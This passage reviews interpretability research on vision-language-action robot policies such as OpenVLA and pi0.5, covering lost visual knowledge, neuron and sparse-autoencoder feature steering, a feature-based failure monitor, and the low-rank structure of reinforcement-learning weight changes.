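*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compares OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the model it was built from. Both were tested on a simulated tabletop holding several boards with pictures such as traffic signs. PrismaticVLM's task was to identify whether a named board was present and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. OpenVLA's task was to put a carrot on the named board. A third model, "aligned", is OpenVLA after further training with an extra loss described below. The table gives success rates.

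| Picture on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Weather icon | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public-information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Performance held up on colour, perhaps because robot demonstrations often mention it, and fell most on signs and icons. Poor motor control cannot explain most of the drop, since the arm put the carrot on the right board in 69 per cent of trials when the instruction named a colour. But the two models did different tasks. OpenVLA may still encode which board shows a yield sign without using that information to guide the arm, so these scores measure whether knowledge affects the action, not whether the features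 contain it.

Kachaev and colleagues asked PrismaticVLM and OpenVLA whether a photograph showed a cup, a bottle or a knife, and plotted the activation at the object's name with t-SNE. The three classes formed separate clusters in PrismaticVLM and overlapped in OpenVLA. Because the name differs between classes, the overlap may reflect changes in how the model processes words as much as changes in vision. The researchers also compared attention maps, which were sharp in Qwen2.5-VL, a different vision-language model, and diffuse in OpenVLA. But OpenVLA was not trained from Qwen2.5-VL, so the contrast may have nothing to do with action training.

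The clearest measurement of visual features is a linear probe that sorts photographs into 100 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy was 79.88 per cent on the released OpenVLA and 77.48 per cent after further training on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. This small loss covers only the last stage of training, since the released OpenVLA had already been trained on robot data. Running the same probe on PrismaticVLM would show how much accuracy was lost in the first, much longer stage.

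To limit the damage, Kachaev and colleagues added a loss that rewards similarity between the policy's image tokens and those of C-RADIOv3, a frozen vision model:

L = L_action + λ·L_align

where L_align is minus the average cosine similarity over image patches. Probe accuracy rose to 82.13 per cent, which is less surprising than it looks, because the loss pulls the features towards a model that itself scores 87.31. The gains in behaviour are more convincing. Averaged over the conditions in each group, success rose from 0.53 to 0.61 with new objects and instructions, from 0.66 to 0.72 with altered visuals, and from 0.33 to 0.39 with altered starting positions and similar changes. Freezing the image encoder instead left success at 0.05 or below, a much worse result than in the smaller policies described earlier. The alignment loss did not bring back the traffic signs or weather icons, however,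 so the better performance doesn't come from restoring the forgotten knowledge.

### What the backbone's neurons still write

A study of a different policy found much less damage. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined the feed-forward layers of π0 and PaliGemma. Such a layer computes

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) · w_i,

where the activation f_i(x) of neuron i depends on the input and the value vector w_i does not. Comparing w_i with the model's vocabulary gives the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. One value vector in PaliGemma, for example, promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

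Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer and checked whether each vector's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They found such patterns about equally often before and after robot training, even though π0 outputs only actions. Action tokens appeared in every layer and were most common in the last. When they compared the policy before and after further training on DROID, almost all the strongest changes again involved action tokens.

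This need not contradict the losses in OpenVLA. A value vector describes a neuron's effect on later layers but not which images activate it, so a neuron could keep promoting "cup" while responding to something other than cups. The two studies also used different policies.

To test whether these neurons affect movement, Häon and colleagues set the activations of selected groups to a fixed value while the robot ran. In ten simulated LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.73 per cent further on average when they did this to "fast" neurons than to "slow" ones. The comparison does not show whether the "fast" neurons speed the arm up or the "slow" ones hold it back. On a real UR5 arm running a version of π0, the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path and the "slow" neurons produced smaller movements, but the results for "high" and "fast" neurons looked much like those with no intervention. Random neurons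 also made little difference. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done. The result therefore does not show how the arm would behave once its own slower movements changed what the camera sees.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition makes single neurons a poor unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features' overlapping directions in these steps:

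1. Record the activation vectors x of one layer over many inputs.
2. Compute a code with one number per dictionary entry, f(x) = ReLU(W·x + b).
3. Rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of the entries' directions, x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x)·u_i, where each u_i has length 1.
4. Adjust W, b, c and the directions to minimize the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i(x).
5. Look at the inputs that activate each entry, propose a meaning, and test it by changing the entry's activation while the network runs.

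The first term of the loss penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes using many entries. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has three dictionary directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions together rebuild it exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, and the third rebuilds it by itself with a strength of 2. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single entry. The penalty also shrinks activations a little, because a strength of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 2. Many autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest numbers in the code.

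This loss has no term for actions, so an entry can describe the activations well without influencing the robot. This is why the last step matters.

### Features of a skill and features of an episode

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained TopK autoencoders on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA. For each feature, they measured four quantities over the training episodes:

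- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once
- onsets o, how many times it switches on in an episode where it is active
- magnitude m, its average peak
- run length r, how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode

They labelled 30 features by hand, 15 as general and 15 as memorized, and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO, the result is

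P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·m − 0.36·r),

where σ turns any number into a probability. A feature that switches on twice in 99 per cent of episodes, with a magnitude of 1 and a run length of 0.1, gets a probability of 0.86. A feature that appears in 2 per cent of episodes and stays on for 80 per cent of each gets 0.11.

| Policy and training data | Features | General | Memorized |
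|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that these policies mostly memorize, and that more varied data reduces memorization. The formula makes both conclusions less certain. A feature that switches on once in every episode, for instance when the robot finishes, is as widespread as a feature can be. But if its magnitude is again 1 and its run length 0.1, its probability is 0.49, so it counts as memorized. DROID has a separate regression, which gives the same four values a probability of 0.83, so part of the difference between the first two rows could come from the change of formula. A feature for a rare object also gets low coverage, even if it recognizes that object anywhere. The comparison would be fairer with one formula and a measure of how often each feature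 fires when its supposed cause is present.

Memorized features can still be interpretable. Swann and colleagues matched 95 of 120 sampled features to an identifiable event or scene, and some of these fell between memorized and general. One responded most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office, and more weakly to chessboards elsewhere. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures but divides general features into those that reflect the current situation and those that predict what comes next.

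To test causation, Swann and colleagues added a feature's direction to π0.5's activations from the tenth time step onwards. Feature F128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. With F128 added, the robot moved above the object and hovered without picking it up. Feature F1902 is active while the robot carries an object to its destination. With F1902 added, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

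These outcomes match the labels closely, and each feature had the same effect on three tasks. But the sample is small, and the steered runs were compared only with unsteered ones. Steering with random directions of the same size, as in the Sokoban study, would show how often an arbitrary disturbance makes a robot hover. Steering memorized features sometimes pushed the arm one way and sometimes apparently replayed a learned movement, so features tied to particular scenes can also influence the policy.

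Swann and colleagues also followed π0.5 as it trained on DROID. Average coverage fell and run length rose, which suggests that features became more specific. A version trained with the gradient blocking of Driess and colleagues went against this trend. But the median probability that a feature was general fell only slightly, from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000, compared with 0.206 for the version with gradient blocking. Swann and colleagues call the evidence weak.

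### Naming features well enough to explain a failure

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute the finding that most features are memorized. They attribute it to how Swann and colleagues built the autoencoder, which received the average of all the tokens in a frame. If a feature has an activation of 3 at one token out of 300 and 0 at the rest, its average is 0.01, and the general look of the scene can easily drown it out. The dictionary for PaliGemma's layers also had only as many entries as the layer has dimensions, so it could not give every overlapping feature its own direction. (Swann and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries left many more entries unused.)

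Ahmed and colleagues encoded each token separately, with a dictionary several times larger than the layer. They also replaced a person's judgement with a naming rule. A feature can take its name only from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The rule compares the moments when the feature fires with the moments when the concept is true:

precision = (both) / (feature fires),  recall = (both) / (concept true)

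If a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes, and there are 1,000 such moments, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.19. Both must exceed a minimum on the episodes used to choose the name and then on new ones, where the firings must also come from several episodes. The researchers report many general features with this method, but the two studies use "general" differently. A feature that detects a rare event in a handful of episodes could satisfy the naming rule and still fail the test based on coverage and onsets.

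A name obtained this way rests on a correlation, so for features that stand for upcoming movements, the researchers also held the activation at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, for twelve of fourteen motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from between 0 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. Random features held at equal strength did not steer the arm. This test is larger and better controlled than the one on the two features above, but holding a feature at a high value throughout an episode is far from normal operation, so the test shows that the feature can drive the movement but not how much it usually does.

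The names are meant to explain failures. A monitor tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, and raises an alarm based on a weighted sum of these numbers. This sum splits exactly into contributions from the named features. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If "gripper closing next" was active and "gripper near bowl" was not, the monitor reports a decision to close too early, whereas an observer might have assumed that the policy misjudged the bowl's position.

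On π0.5, the monitor separated failing from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The layer's raw activations reached 0.988, so the autoencoder mainly adds an explanation, although the monitor did produce half as many false alarms. The explanation shows what contributed to the alarm score, not what caused the failure, and a feature can predict failure without causing it. In the example, one could test the diagnosis by switching off "gripper closing next" during the approach and checking whether the robot then grasps the bowl. The explanation also misses any cause that isn't on the fixed list.

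### Reinforcement learning in a few directions

Most VLAs learn by imitation, but developers increasingly add a stage of reinforcement learning. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures the effective rank of the weight changes from this stage, defined as the number of singular directions that account for 95 per cent of the squared change. In the part of the action expert that the paper calls the timestep modules, changes from reinforcement learning had an effective rank of 6 to 30, compared with 250 to 650 for changes from imitation. In the attention and feed-forward layers, changes from reinforcement learning still had a high rank.

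The timestep modules take τ, which measures how far denoising has progressed, and output vectors that scale, shift and gate the action expert's activations. They receive no image, instruction or information about the task's progress, so at a given τ they output the same vectors whether the camera shows a bowl or a mug.

Oh and colleagues then combined weights from before and after reinforcement learning. One version used the retrained weights only in the timestep modules, and another used them only in the attention and feed-forward layers. The table gives success rates in per cent.

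| Policy and benchmark | Before | After | Timestep modules only | Other layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 62.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4 | 90.3 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO Spatial | 75.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

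In π0.5, the timestep modules alone recover nearly all of the improvement. The backbone does not receive the action expert's activations, so in this version a given image produces the same backbone features as before, and a probe on the backbone would find no change. Success on ManiSkill more than doubled because the action expert used those features differently.

The results for the two GR00T policies are less clear-cut. In N1.5, neither part has much effect alone, so the gain depends on changes that work together. In N1.6, either part alone is enough to produce the gain.

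Reinforcement learning's changes to these modules have a low rank mainly because it trains the action expert only on the few values of τ the robot uses when it acts, while imitation trains it on every value between 0 and 1. Each gradient for a weight matrix in these modules is an output correction multiplied by the embedding of τ. With four fixed embeddings, any sum of such gradients has a rank of at most four. The embeddings also change during training, which may be why the measured ranks are higher. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation to the same few values of τ, its changes had a low rank too, so the low rank is not a sign that a policy learns simpler things from reward than from demonstrations.

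### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Dictionary entry numbers, such as F13 in the Ms. Pac-Man agents, identify entries only within a single training run. For language models, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training one autoencoder on pooled activations from the original model and all its later checkpoints, then encoding every checkpoint with that fixed dictionary. Each entry keeps the same direction throughout, and its drift is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first. Over 13 checkpoints of a small model learning mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting. Adding their directions to the original model raised its score for correct, properly formatted answers from 0.050 to 0.192, about level with the trained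 model's 0.175. However, if training rotates the direction that encodes the ball in the paddle game, the old entry in a fixed dictionary weakens and others strengthen, which looks like a lost feature although the information remains. A feature that exists only briefly may contribute too few examples to get an entry. The dictionary also doesn't show changes in how later layers use a feature, such as reversed controls. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, handled rotation with a crosscoder, which gives each model its own direction for a shared entry.

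None of the robot studies above follows individual features through training in this way. Swann and colleagues compared the overall distribution of their generality scores at several checkpoints, which doesn't show whether any particular feature survived. An experimenter could run PaliGemma and successive checkpoints of π0.5 on the same recorded images and instructions, then train a crosscoder on the pooled activations. This could show whether a feature for cups kept its direction, rotated or disappeared. Steering that feature at each checkpoint would show when it began to move the arm.
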